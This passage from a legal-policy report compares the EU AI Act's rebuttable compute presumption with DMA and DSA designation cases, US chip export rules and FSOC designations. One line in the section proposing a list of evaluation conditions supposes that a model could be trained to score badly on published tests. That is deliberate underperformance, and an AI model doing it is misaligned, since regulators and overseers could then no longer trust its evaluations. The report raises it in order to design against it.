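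The court also said that during an investigation the Commission must examine the case diligently and impartially, and can't rely only on what the company submits. But it doesn't have to look for every fact that might be relevant. The Commission had questioned Edge's competitors about AI features, private browsing and other possible advantages, and Opera could not point to any specific evidence that the Commission had ignored.

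### iPadOS, designated below the thresholds

The European Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for its tablet operating system, iPadOS, on 29 April 2024, even though iPadOS did not meet all the thresholds, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025). iPadOS was close to the end-user threshold and had about eleven times the required number of business users. The Commission had first intended to list it together with iOS, the iPhone's operating system, in its September 2023 decision.

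The Commission used Article 3(8), which lets it designate a company that meets the three conditions but misses a threshold. The Commission then bears the burden of proof and must consider factors such as network effects, users' switching costs and advantages from data. It aims to finish within twelve months, compared with five months for an investigation after a rebuttal.

Opera wanted the Commission to apply the same factors to Edge. The court refused, because lawmakers had dropped an earlier proposal to use one set of criteria for both procedures. The AI Act also lists criteria for designation, in Annex XIII, but Article 52(2), on rebuttals, doesn't mention them. A developer that bases its rebuttal on a favourable criterion from that annex, such as a small number of registered users, should therefore explain why that criterion is relevant to a rebuttal.

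### Why Meta lost on Messenger

In its July 2023 notification, Meta presented Facebook, Messenger and the classified-ads service Marketplace as parts of a single social network. The Commission treated them as three separate services and designated Meta for all three. Meta sued, and the General Court ruled on 3 June 2026 in *Meta v Commission* (T-1078/23).

Meta had not tried to rebut the presumption for Facebook. It objected mainly that the Commission had not treated Messenger as part of Facebook. The court held that Messenger was a separate service, because most people opened it through its own mobile app and users could keep using it after deactivating their Facebook accounts.

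In its rebuttal for Messenger, Meta claimed that the service carried no more than 5% of communication between businesses and consumers, most of which took place by telephone and email. (The public version of the judgment gives only a range of 0% to 5%.) This did not help Meta, although a similarly small share of searches had been enough for Microsoft in the case of Bing.

The difference was in what each percentage measured. Microsoft compared Bing with other search engines, while Meta compared Messenger with a total that included telephone calls. Meta also used a calculation method from competition law without explaining why it was relevant. The court did not rule out such a comparison in principle, but Meta had not justified it. There was also strong evidence against Meta, because Messenger had millions of business users, against a threshold of 10,000, and was the second most used communication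 app, after WhatsApp, in a survey by European regulators.

Meta also pointed out that 73% of users had more than one messaging service. That figure covered only Germany in 2021 and did not show how much time people spent on each service. Other evidence came too late. For example, the judges refused to consider a document meant to show that consumers had to agree before businesses could message them, because Meta first submitted it in court.

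### Why the court annulled the Marketplace decision

The relevant part of the DMA covered Marketplace only if businesses used it to sell to consumers. Because Meta did not officially identify business sellers, the Commission counted "power sellers", people who had posted at least 28 listings in one month, at least 80% of them in the same category. There were more than 100,000 power sellers in each year from 2020 to 2022.

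On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta limited sellers to 20 listings a month in the general category and to five each for vehicles, car parts and property. Under these limits, no seller could meet the Commission's definition of a power seller. Meta had announced the change in its notification and confirmed it on 3 August, but the Commission still wrote in its decision that Meta was "in the process of implementing" the limits. It reasoned that it only had to consider the previous three financial years.

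The court held that this was a legal error. The DMA's user thresholds are based on past years, but whether a service belongs to a regulated category depends on the facts on the day of the decision. The Commission had also failed to explain why Marketplace still qualified after the change. In court, it argued that a seller could still post 240 listings a year, but the judges rejected this explanation partly because it did not appear in the decision.

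The court annulled Meta's Marketplace designation because of the legal error and the missing reasons, without deciding whether Meta's arguments rebutted the presumption.

The victory mattered less in practice because the Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list on 23 April 2025. Meta had requested the removal on 5 March 2024, and the service had fewer than 10,000 business users that year, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). The removal took effect only from the date of the decision, but an annulment applies retroactively, so it also covers the preceding period of more than a year in which Meta had to comply with the DMA.

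An AI developer that sends the Commission new test results before a decision can rely on the judgment. The Guidelines call for the information available at notification, but the General Court expects the Commission to have the most complete and reliable information possible when it decides. If the finished model turned out much weaker than forecast, the Commission would have to consider that and, if it decided the result made no difference, explain why. It would not have to discuss every number. In the Messenger part of the case, the judges accepted that the Commission had not mentioned some of Meta's usage data, because its reasons for rejecting Meta's argument were clear enough.

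### Arguments that work and arguments that don't count

The most successful argument has been that a service is small compared with similar services. Wolters Kluwer infers from the February 2024 decisions that companies with more than 10% of usage should think twice about submitting a rebuttal. That is a useful rule of thumb but not a legal limit, and it depends on what is measured. Edge escaped designation even though it had well over 10% of usage on Windows.

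Low use by businesses also helped companies escape gatekeeper status. Few advertisers relied exclusively on Microsoft Advertising, for example, and many used it only as a second choice. Companies have benefited too from showing that they lack control over their users or over an important part of their service, but this evidence seems to help most when the service is small.

The European Commission and the courts disregard arguments about the consequences of designation. Microsoft warned that regulating Bing and Edge would strengthen Google, because many users asked to choose a search engine would pick Google. The Commission did not assess this claim because it was irrelevant to whether Bing was an important gateway. Meta argued that designating Messenger would discourage companies from developing separate features. The court replied that innovation is not among the criteria for designation.

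A European AI developer should expect the same answer if it argues that systemic-risk duties would help its larger American rivals. That may be a good reason to raise the compute threshold, but it is not evidence of a particular model's capabilities or risks.

Companies also have difficulty relying on exemptions granted to others. Meta noted that the Commission had exempted Gmail and Outlook.com despite their millions of users, but it did not show that their circumstances were comparable to Messenger's. An AI developer citing a rival's successful rebuttal would similarly have to show that the two models performed alike on the same tests.

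### How a model developer's position differs

Capability is harder to measure than use. An annex to the DMA explains how to count users. For a messaging service, for example, an active end user is someone who takes part in at least one conversation a month. The AI Act has no such definition for capabilities, and a model's benchmark score can change considerably with the prompts and tools it gets. Independent measurements of Edge differed by 0.2 percentage points, whereas the invented 120-billion-parameter model scored either 0.67 or 1.38, depending on who tested it.

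User figures can be unreliable too. Meta estimated Messenger's business users from data for a single week in 2020, and the Commission accepted the estimate because Meta provided no better one. A developer without perfect data should submit its best estimate and explain the estimate's limits.

The Commission's investigation also helped Microsoft prove its case. The Commission questioned rival browser makers, website owners and software developers. Most rivals considered Edge an important gateway, but the answers from businesses and others in the industry supported Microsoft. The AI Act does not provide for such an investigation after a rebuttal, so a developer has to collect most of the comparative evidence itself.

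Most of the successful DMA rebuttals relied on commercial weakness, which is poor evidence of what a model can do. A model with 1% of the market can be as capable as the market leader. Dependence on another company's technology would not help a developer much either. Relying on Blink limited Microsoft's influence over websites, but a model built with another company's design or software can be as capable as one its developer built entirely itself.

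Outsiders will find it harder to challenge a mistaken acceptance under the AI Act. Opera could sue because it would probably have appeared on the choice screen and gained users. Systemic-risk duties don't give rivals a comparable benefit, so a competitor would struggle to show that an acceptance affected it in the same way. It might not find out about the decision, because the Commission doesn't have to publish it.

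Models also change much faster than markets. Edge's share of web traffic in Europe rose by only about half a percentage point between the summers of 2022 and 2023, even though Microsoft added an AI chatbot in between, so the Commission could still rely on 2022 figures after a five-month investigation. OpenAI released o1-preview only four months after GPT-4o, and it scored 2.79 on the formula by Hobbhahn and colleagues, compared with 0.99 for GPT-4o. The leading models could therefore change during a five-month review, which helps a developer whose model stays the same but not one that keeps training it. Either way, the developer should date its results and make the tests easy to repeat, so that it can update the comparison before the Commission decides.

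## Laws whose thresholds cannot be rebutted

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal content and other online harms, imposes extra duties on any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever risk it poses. A company can dispute the number or argue that the law doesn't cover its kind of service, but it can't avoid the duties by proving that the service is harmless. Microsoft kept Bing and Edge out of gatekeeper status by showing that they mattered less than their user numbers suggested, but the DSA doesn't allow that argument. Some AI laws outside the EU use compute thresholds in much the same way.

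### Classification by number of users

The DSA's threshold of 45 million users corresponds to 10% of the EU population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission can also rely on figures it has requested or any other information available to it (Garot, 2026, *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*). If a service reaches the threshold, the Commission must designate it.

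The company then has to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for an independent audit, give researchers access to data, publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, and pay the Commission a yearly fee. It also has to offer users recommendations that aren't based on profiling.

The European Commission most recently designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, on 31 August 2026. According to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three had declared that they exceeded the threshold, and they have until January 2027 to comply. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that ChatGPT had 159.1 million EU users, Reddit 57.2 million and Roblox 46.6 million. Roblox exceeded the threshold by less than 4% and has no way to rebut its designation, whereas the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model, which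 is 8% over the AI Act's threshold, can argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission counts ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act because it can answer questions by searching the web, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). This status applies to the service, whereas systemic-risk status under the AI Act applies to a model, so ChatGPT would keep its Digital Services Act duties even if OpenAI persuaded the Commission that one of its models was an exception under the AI Act.

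### Zalando's dispute over the count

The Commission designated the German fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023 because more than 83 million people a month, on average, used its site. Zalando sells its own stock but also lets other companies sell through its "Partner Programme". Only the partner business is an online platform under the DSA, because it is the only part where Zalando publishes information from others. The relevant number was therefore how many people had seen partners' information.

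Zalando put it at about 31 million. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the company based this estimate on the value of the partners' sales. This implies that partners accounted for about 37% of sales, since 31 million is 37% of 83 million. Zalando's website gives another figure of 27 million customers a month "directly exposed" to partners' products.

The General Court rejected the sales-based calculation in September 2025 (case T-348/23). Sales can't measure how many people were exposed to a partner's information, because someone who looks at the partner's shoes and buys nothing has still seen it. Garot reports that a company can't exclude visitors just because they haven't registered, haven't bought anything, or refused cookies.

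Zalando had no better way to separate the two groups. When it and a partner sold the same product, both offers appeared on one page, and customers learned who the seller was only after, for example, choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as exposed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). To get below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million visitors (46% of the total) had seen nothing from a partner. The court would have accepted a reliable count.

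So the DSA's fixed threshold can still involve a rebuttable assumption, but only about the count.

Zalando also complained that the DSA does not say exactly how to count users. The minimum visit length that makes someone a user can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. The judges replied that a rule can be flexible without being unlawfully vague, and that each company is responsible for choosing a reliable method that doesn't undercount. If rivals used worse methods, the judges reasoned, they were failing to follow the law, which did not make the law itself defective.

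The court saw little harm in overcounting, because designation depends only on whether the number reaches 45 million. This reasoning is convincing for a site with 83 million visitors, but not for one near the threshold. If Roblox had overstated its users by 4%, the mistake would have changed its legal status.

An AI developer faces a similar problem if it wants to leave failed experiments or safety tests out of its compute total. Suppose its chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations and it attributes 0.3 × 10^25 of them to this work. If it has no logs that separate the two, the Commission could cite *Zalando* and count all the operations. An estimate based on each team's share of the budget might fail for the same reason as Zalando's sales figures, because the threshold is based on compute rather than money. The developer should label its training runs when it starts them.

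### Amazon's challenge to the threshold itself

Amazon did not dispute that its shop had more than 45 million users, but argued that the threshold was unlawful because it covered online shops. Under Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company that challenges an EU decision can also challenge the law behind it. The General Court therefore let Amazon raise this argument, but rejected it in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (case T-367/23, 19 November 2025).

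Amazon's main argument was that online shops pose no systemic risk because they don't depend on one another, whereas the collapse of one bank can bring down others. The court replied that the DSA uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk to society that arises because a service reaches a large part of the population, and that one shop can pose such a risk by itself.

Amazon also argued that the advertisements and reviews on its site are mostly about products and so pose little threat to elections or public health. The judges pointed to Amazon's advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, deceptive claims and pictures of children cycling without helmets. Amazon did not deny that users could post such material. It also accepted that illegal products could appear on marketplaces, although it considered this more likely on small ones, which have less reputation to protect.

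The court held that Amazon's site could still expose many people to illegal content in future, even if Amazon had checked its listings effectively so far. The Commission takes a similar view of safeguards under the AI Act.

Amazon argued that lawmakers could instead have used qualitative criteria or a rebuttable presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the DSA, but expected case-by-case decisions to be slower, costlier and less certain. Neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it disputed the extra time and cost. The court concluded that their alternatives would have delayed the DSA's duties and used up resources the Commission needed for other work.

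The court's ruling does not show that a fixed threshold is the better design. The court accepted that the DSA's duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, but lawmakers have wide discretion over complex economic and social choices. It would therefore have intervened only if the threshold had been "manifestly inappropriate", and it said that the existence of a milder option did not prove that.

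By that standard, EU lawmakers could probably have made the AI Act's 10^25 threshold irrebuttable too. But they didn't, so the Commission can't use the *Amazon* judgment to excuse a superficial review of a developer's evidence. A developer whose rebuttal fails could challenge the threshold itself, as Amazon did. That challenge would probably fail, partly because a rebuttable threshold is easier to defend as proportionate.

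### Appeals, and leaving the list

Zalando and Amazon have both appealed to the Court of Justice, and the Commission has cross-appealed in Amazon's case. The appeals were pending in October 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports that Zalando argues six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and that it reversed the burden of proof.

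The argument about the burden of proof has some force, because the DSA contains no presumption that every visitor to a mixed site has seen third-party content. But only Zalando can find out what its visitors saw. If the Commission had to prove what they saw, a company could avoid designation by keeping poor records.

Four pornography sites have also sued. Pornhub's case was still pending in July 2026, according to Garot, while the court had removed the XNXX and XVideos cases from its register in February. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, but the company continued its lawsuit. The subject headings in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) indicate that it still had a legal interest in a ruling, though it lost on 14 October 2026. An AI developer whose status had ended could likewise have reason to continue a case about the period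 when the duties applied.

A platform loses its status under the DSA if it stays below 45 million users for a whole year. A model's training compute never falls, so a model classified by compute alone would keep its status unless lawmakers raised the threshold. Compute thresholds therefore need regular updating more than user thresholds do.

The dispute about how to count users is also unresolved. The DSA lets the Commission set a binding method, but by July 2026 it had not done so. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission should have set its method of counting users in a delegated act. The court gave the Commission a year to adopt one and wanted the same method for every purpose under the DSA. The Commission appealed, and in February 2026 it moved the task down its list of priorities, according to *EU deprioritizes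 setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Compute thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's figure. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose "foundation model" above this threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

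SB 53 has no designation procedure. A developer works out for itself whether the law covers it, and a dispute would reach a court only if California's attorney general sued. The developer could then argue that its compute or revenue was below the law's thresholds, or that its model was too specialised to be a foundation model. It could not defend itself by showing that the model was weak or harmless.

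The count can be contentious here too. The total includes the operations used for the original training run and for any changes a developer makes to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original run. If that run took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a literal reading might make the company a frontier developer as well. The AI Act's Guidelines avoid this result with their one-third rule.

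SB 53 leaves any change to its threshold to the legislature. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The agreed version had the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue condition, and was to take effect in January 2027. As in California, a weak benchmark score would not exempt a developer.

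South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to parliament. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but meeting it is not enough on its own, because the criteria also concern whether the system uses the most advanced technology and whether its risks could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

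A Korean developer above the threshold can therefore raise some of the arguments that Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act allows. It may even be in a better position, because its arguments concern conditions for coverage rather than exceptions, and an authority applying a rule normally has to show that the rule's conditions are met. Korea's law also lets companies ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact", a separate category for AI in sensitive fields such as health care. This procedure is a useful model for compute thresholds because the company gets an answer without breaking the law first.

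The table compares these laws on the points that matter for a challenge.

| Law | Threshold | Further condition | Can a developer or platform escape by showing low risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 45 million monthly EU users | The service is an online platform or search engine | No |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | No |
| RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | No |
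| Korean AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP | Advanced technology and serious, widespread risk | Yes, by disputing the further conditions |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None for the presumption | Yes, through a rebuttal |

None of the three 10^26 thresholds would catch the 120-billion-parameter model, which used about a ninth of that amount.

### When a fixed threshold is good enough

A fixed threshold is easiest to justify when the number measures part of the danger. In Amazon's case, the court noted that the more people use a shop, the more people can buy a dangerous product there. Compute is a less direct measure of danger. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. They warn that a compute threshold can include expensive models that society hardly relies on, while missing smaller ones built into critical infrastructure. A right of rebuttal is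 therefore more important for AI models than for platforms, although it helps only when a model has been wrongly included.

Designation is faster with a fixed threshold. Amazon published its user number on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated it 67 days later, on 25 April, after consulting Amazon and Luxembourg. Under the Digital Markets Act, an investigation alone takes about five months. Under the AI Act, a slow answer to a rebuttal mostly hurts the developer, because its duties continue while it waits.

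A fixed threshold gives less certainty than it appears to, because parties can still dispute what to count. Zalando's user figures ranged from 27 million to 83 million, depending on which users were included. Compute estimates also depend on what is included. If developers could not rebut the AI Act's presumption, those near 10^25 FLOP would have a strong incentive to dispute whether recalculated steps and discarded synthetic data count toward the total. Being able to argue about the model itself makes the exact count somewhat less important.

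A fixed threshold gives every company above it the same status, however good its lawyers are, but this means a fashion shop has the same status as a social network. Garot notes that the judges in *Zalando* seemed to accept that some platforms pose greater risks than others. The DSA partly accounts for this by requiring each platform to assess its own risks and take measures suited to them, so a shop that poses no threat to elections should have little to do about elections. The shop is still subject to the audit and the fee.

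The value of a rebuttal depends on how much the duties cost and how many harmless models the threshold covers. Suppose a threshold covers 20 harmless models, the duties cost EUR 2 million per model, and each rebuttal costs the developer and the regulator a combined EUR 0.5 million. The table shows the result if the developers of all 20 models contest successfully (all figures are invented).

| | Harmless models caught | Cost of duties without rebuttals | Cost of rebuttals | Saving from rebuttals |
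|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 20 | EUR 40 million | EUR 10 million | EUR 30 million |
| Lighter duties, EUR 0.3 million per model | 20 | EUR 6 million | EUR 10 million | None: a loss of EUR 4 million |
| Higher threshold | 4 | EUR 8 million | EUR 2 million | EUR 6 million |

Lighter duties would make compliance cheaper for everyone. With a higher threshold, rebuttals still save money, but perhaps not enough to pay for the staff and guidance that a fair procedure needs. The calculation also leaves out mistakes. One dangerous model wrongly exempted after a rebuttal could cause more than EUR 30 million of damage, although a regulator that examined the evidence properly would make such mistakes less often.

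California combines both remedies. Most of its duties concern publishing and reporting, and its threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. For now, that makes the lack of a rebuttal tolerable. It will become less tolerable if the legislature leaves the threshold unchanged and about 30 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, as Epoch AI projected. The revenue condition will still spare small companies the heavier duties, but revenue does not measure risk. A company with $400 million in revenue and one of the world's best models would avoid those duties, while a richer company with a mediocre model would not.

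The AI Act needs a rebuttal procedure much more than SB 53 does, because its duties are heavier and its lower threshold already covers many models well behind the leading ones. Raising the threshold would reduce that need but not remove it.

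## Rebuttal in chip export controls and financial regulation

A developer that contests the AI Act's presumption can't know in advance which evidence will be enough. A US export rule for advanced chips removes that uncertainty by listing the proof that companies can use. In US financial regulation, a council of regulators designates firms one by one, without a presumption. In 2016, it lifted the designation of a firm that had made itself less risky.

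### Why chipmakers face a presumption

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to export powerful AI chips to China and many other countries. The controls cover any chip whose "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

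The company that makes a chip often can't check this figure. Foundries such as TSMC make chips that other companies design, and a customer may lie about a design's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the design file. A customer can also order modest pieces of silicon, called dies, and pay another company to package them into a more powerful product. TSMC, for example, made dies for the Chinese company Sophgo that turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

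In January 2025, BIS introduced a presumption for foundries and packaging companies. If they want to export a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. Many harmless chips use the same technology. A company that can't overcome the presumption may still export the chip if it meets the licence requirements for controlled chips.

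### The proof that companies can use

The rule gives three ways to overcome the presumption and specifies who must vouch for what.

| Route | Who attests | What they attest |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as "authorised" | The chip's performance is below the controlled levels |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
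| Packaging by a vetted company | One of the packaging companies on BIS's list | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips typically need, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Authorised designers are companies based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, with no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. They have to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, and the foundry reports this information to BIS every quarter. An assurance from any other customer is not enough.

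With the right attestation, the foundry overcomes the presumption without convincing an official about that particular chip. BIS does most of its checking beforehand, when it decides which companies to trust. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission assesses each developer's arguments, and even a developer that submits everything the Guidelines recommend may lose.

### Why a transistor count is better proof than a test score

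BIS chose measures that companies in the supply chain can verify. A foundry knows which technology it used and can work with the packaging company to establish the transistor count.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the largest number of transistors its technology can fit into a square millimetre. Suppose that number is 100 million (an invented figure). A die of 250 square millimetres then counts as 25 billion transistors, which is below the limit. A die of 320 square millimetres counts as 32 billion, which is above the limit, but the foundry may use the design file for a more precise estimate. If that estimate is 27 billion, the chip passes. Two of the smaller dies in one package count as 50 billion and fail, because the limit applies to the whole package.

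The simple estimate of a chip's transistor count is deliberately too high, so a chip with an estimate below 30 billion must be under the limit. Benchmark results tend to understate what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may get more out of it. A low score therefore only suggests that a model is weak, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate the most that a model could do.

Transistor count is still only a proxy for performance. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit.

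### The rule in late 2026

The presumption still stands, but since 19 November 2026 some companies have had fewer ways to overcome it.

For a while it was unclear whether the US government would enforce the foundry rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide chip controls from the same month as the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware reported that the announcement also covered the foundry rule, and in August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, urged the government to enforce it. But in April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had moved one of the foundry rule's deadlines to 31 December, which would have made little sense if BIS had abandoned the rule. After that date, designers count as authorised only if they have applied for full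 approval.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption. Designers have fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in countries where advanced chip exports require a licence. The same limits can apply if a designer's parent company is headquartered in such a country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

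이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that these designers can no longer rely on a transistor count and have only the trusted-designer route left. The change affects companies linked to China, Russia and other countries of concern, and also to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and splitting AI chips into parts that each stay below the limit.

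The change also hurts honest companies. Suppose a small Malaysian company designs a car chip with 12 billion transistors. Until November, BIS would have accepted that count as proof if a vetted packaging company attested to it, but it no longer does, even for the same chip.

### What a list for AI models could contain

The Commission could publish similar conditions for AI models and promise to accept any rebuttal that meets them. They might look like this:

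- An evaluator that the AI Office has vetted, rather than the developer, runs the tests.
- The tests come from a published set, but some of the questions are secret.
- The evaluator tests the model with its refusals removed and with the tools customers will use, and tries some fine-tuning.
- The model trails the weakest model in the leading group by a fixed margin.
- The model isn't close to the leaders in any of the Code of Practice's four risk areas, such as cyber offence.
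- The developer has the model tested again after any substantial further training.

Many cases would depend on how the margin is worded. If the weakest leading model is OpenAI's o1-preview, the regulator's results put the invented 120-billion-parameter model behind it by 9 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, 22 on GPQA-diamond, 13 on MATH-level-5 and 7 on HumanEval, or about 13 on average. The invented model would pass if the Commission required an average gap of 10 points, but fail if it required 10 points on every test. A developer that knew the condition beforehand could judge whether a rebuttal was worth the money.

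A list would also save the AI Office time, because officials could settle the easy cases by checking a report against it. The main drawback is that people who know the conditions can arrange to meet them, as the shell companies did with the transistor limit. This would be easier for a developer, which could train its model to do badly on the published tests, so the list includes secret questions and fine-tuning.

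The Commission shouldn't copy the trusted-designer route. It would mostly help large companies with a long record of compliance, and classification under the AI Act depends on the model rather than the company's reputation. But the scheduled increases in the transistor limit would be worth copying, since the Act contains no timetable for raising its compute threshold.

Timing is a harder problem because a developer often has to notify the Commission before it has trained its model, whereas a foundry or packaging company can count the transistors in a chip that already exists. The Commission could accept a forecast provisionally and require the real tests within, say, a month after training ends. It already reserves the right to withdraw an acceptance that was based on incorrect information.

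Developers should also be able to succeed with evidence outside the list, because a video generator, for example, may not fit tests designed for language models. Article 52(2) lets a provider submit any sufficiently substantiated arguments, so the Commission couldn't use its Guidelines to rule out such evidence. It could still put the list in the Guidelines as a promise to developers, or add benchmarks to the law itself through a delegated act.

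### MetLife's case against its designation

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a group of US financial regulators that Congress created in 2010. It can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules if the company's financial distress could threaten US financial stability. The Council has to consider ten factors, including the company's debts, its size and its ties to other large firms. This process is closer to designation under Annex XIII of the AI Act than to the compute presumption, because the regulator has to make the case against each company.

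The Council used this power to designate four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm. Only MetLife sued, according to Paul, Weiss (2016). It had to show that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a test US courts use to decide whether an authority acted reasonably.

The court accepted that the Council could designate an insurer like MetLife, as Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) explains. But on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation for two reasons.

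One ground for the ruling was that the Council had not followed its own guidance. According to Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, it had disregarded two of the definitions it had adopted years earlier. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that the Council never analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, but assumed the distress and asked what would follow. The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to cause significant damage to the broader economy, but the Council had not estimated the losses that would lead to such damage.

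The other reason was that the Council had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, the judge reasoned that an authority that ignores the costs can't know whether its decision does more harm than good.

The government announced an appeal within days, but no higher court ruled on these reasons. According to the encyclopaedia article *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the Council settled the case in January 2018, after a change of administration. MetLife stayed free of the designation.

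The argument about costs would probably fail in a rebuttal under the AI Act, since the EU courts have treated the burden of compliance as irrelevant to gatekeeper status. The argument about guidance is more useful, because EU courts also expect authorities to follow their own guidelines. Likelihood also matters, because the AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. If the Commission designated the ESM3 protein models by showing only how severe a biological attack would be, and not how likely, its decision would have much the same weakness as the one against MetLife.

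MetLife also gained more by winning in court than an AI developer could by overturning the rejection of its rebuttal. MetLife's status depended on the Council's decision, so it ended when the court struck that decision down, whereas a model above the compute threshold would stay classified until the Commission decided again.

An authority can avoid part of this problem by making fewer commitments in its guidance. In 2019 the Council committed to assessing both the likelihood of distress and the costs and benefits of a designation, but it dropped both commitments in November 2023. A company therefore has to check which version of the guidance applies to its case. The Commission can also rewrite its Guidelines, but it cannot rewrite the Act's definition of risk.

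### How GE Capital got out

GE Capital was the first company the Council released from designation, and it secured that release by changing its business. Hughes Hubbard's *A Retooled General Electric* (2016) describes this as an alternative to suing.

When the Council designated GE Capital in July 2013, it was worried mainly about two ways the company's distress could spread. Other financial firms had lent it a lot of money, much of it through commercial paper, which is short-term debt that investors can quickly stop renewing. If investors stopped renewing it, GE Capital might have to sell assets quickly, which could lower the value of similar assets at other firms. The Council also worried that GE Capital's customers could lose a major source of credit.

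The table shows how much had changed by the Council's 2016 review, using figures from the Financial Stability Oversight Council's public explanation (2016).

| | End of 2012 | 2016 review |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Share of the US commercial paper market | 3.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |
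| Loans and leases to customers | $277 billion | $72 billion |
| Highly liquid assets, as a share of all assets | 10% | 29% |

GE Capital had sold about $272 billion of assets, including its US banks, and had stopped lending to American consumers. General Electric had also taken over or guaranteed most of GE Capital's debts.

GE Capital began discussing its plans with officials in early 2015 and formally requested that its designation be rescinded on 31 March 2016. The Financial Stability Oversight Council granted the request 89 days later, on 28 June. The vote was unanimous, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

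The Council reassessed the dangers it had identified in 2013 to see how far each had diminished, so the company had been able to learn from the original reasons what it needed to change. GE Capital did not have to eliminate every risk. It was still a complicated international company and one of the largest aircraft lessors, but its failure no longer threatened the financial system.

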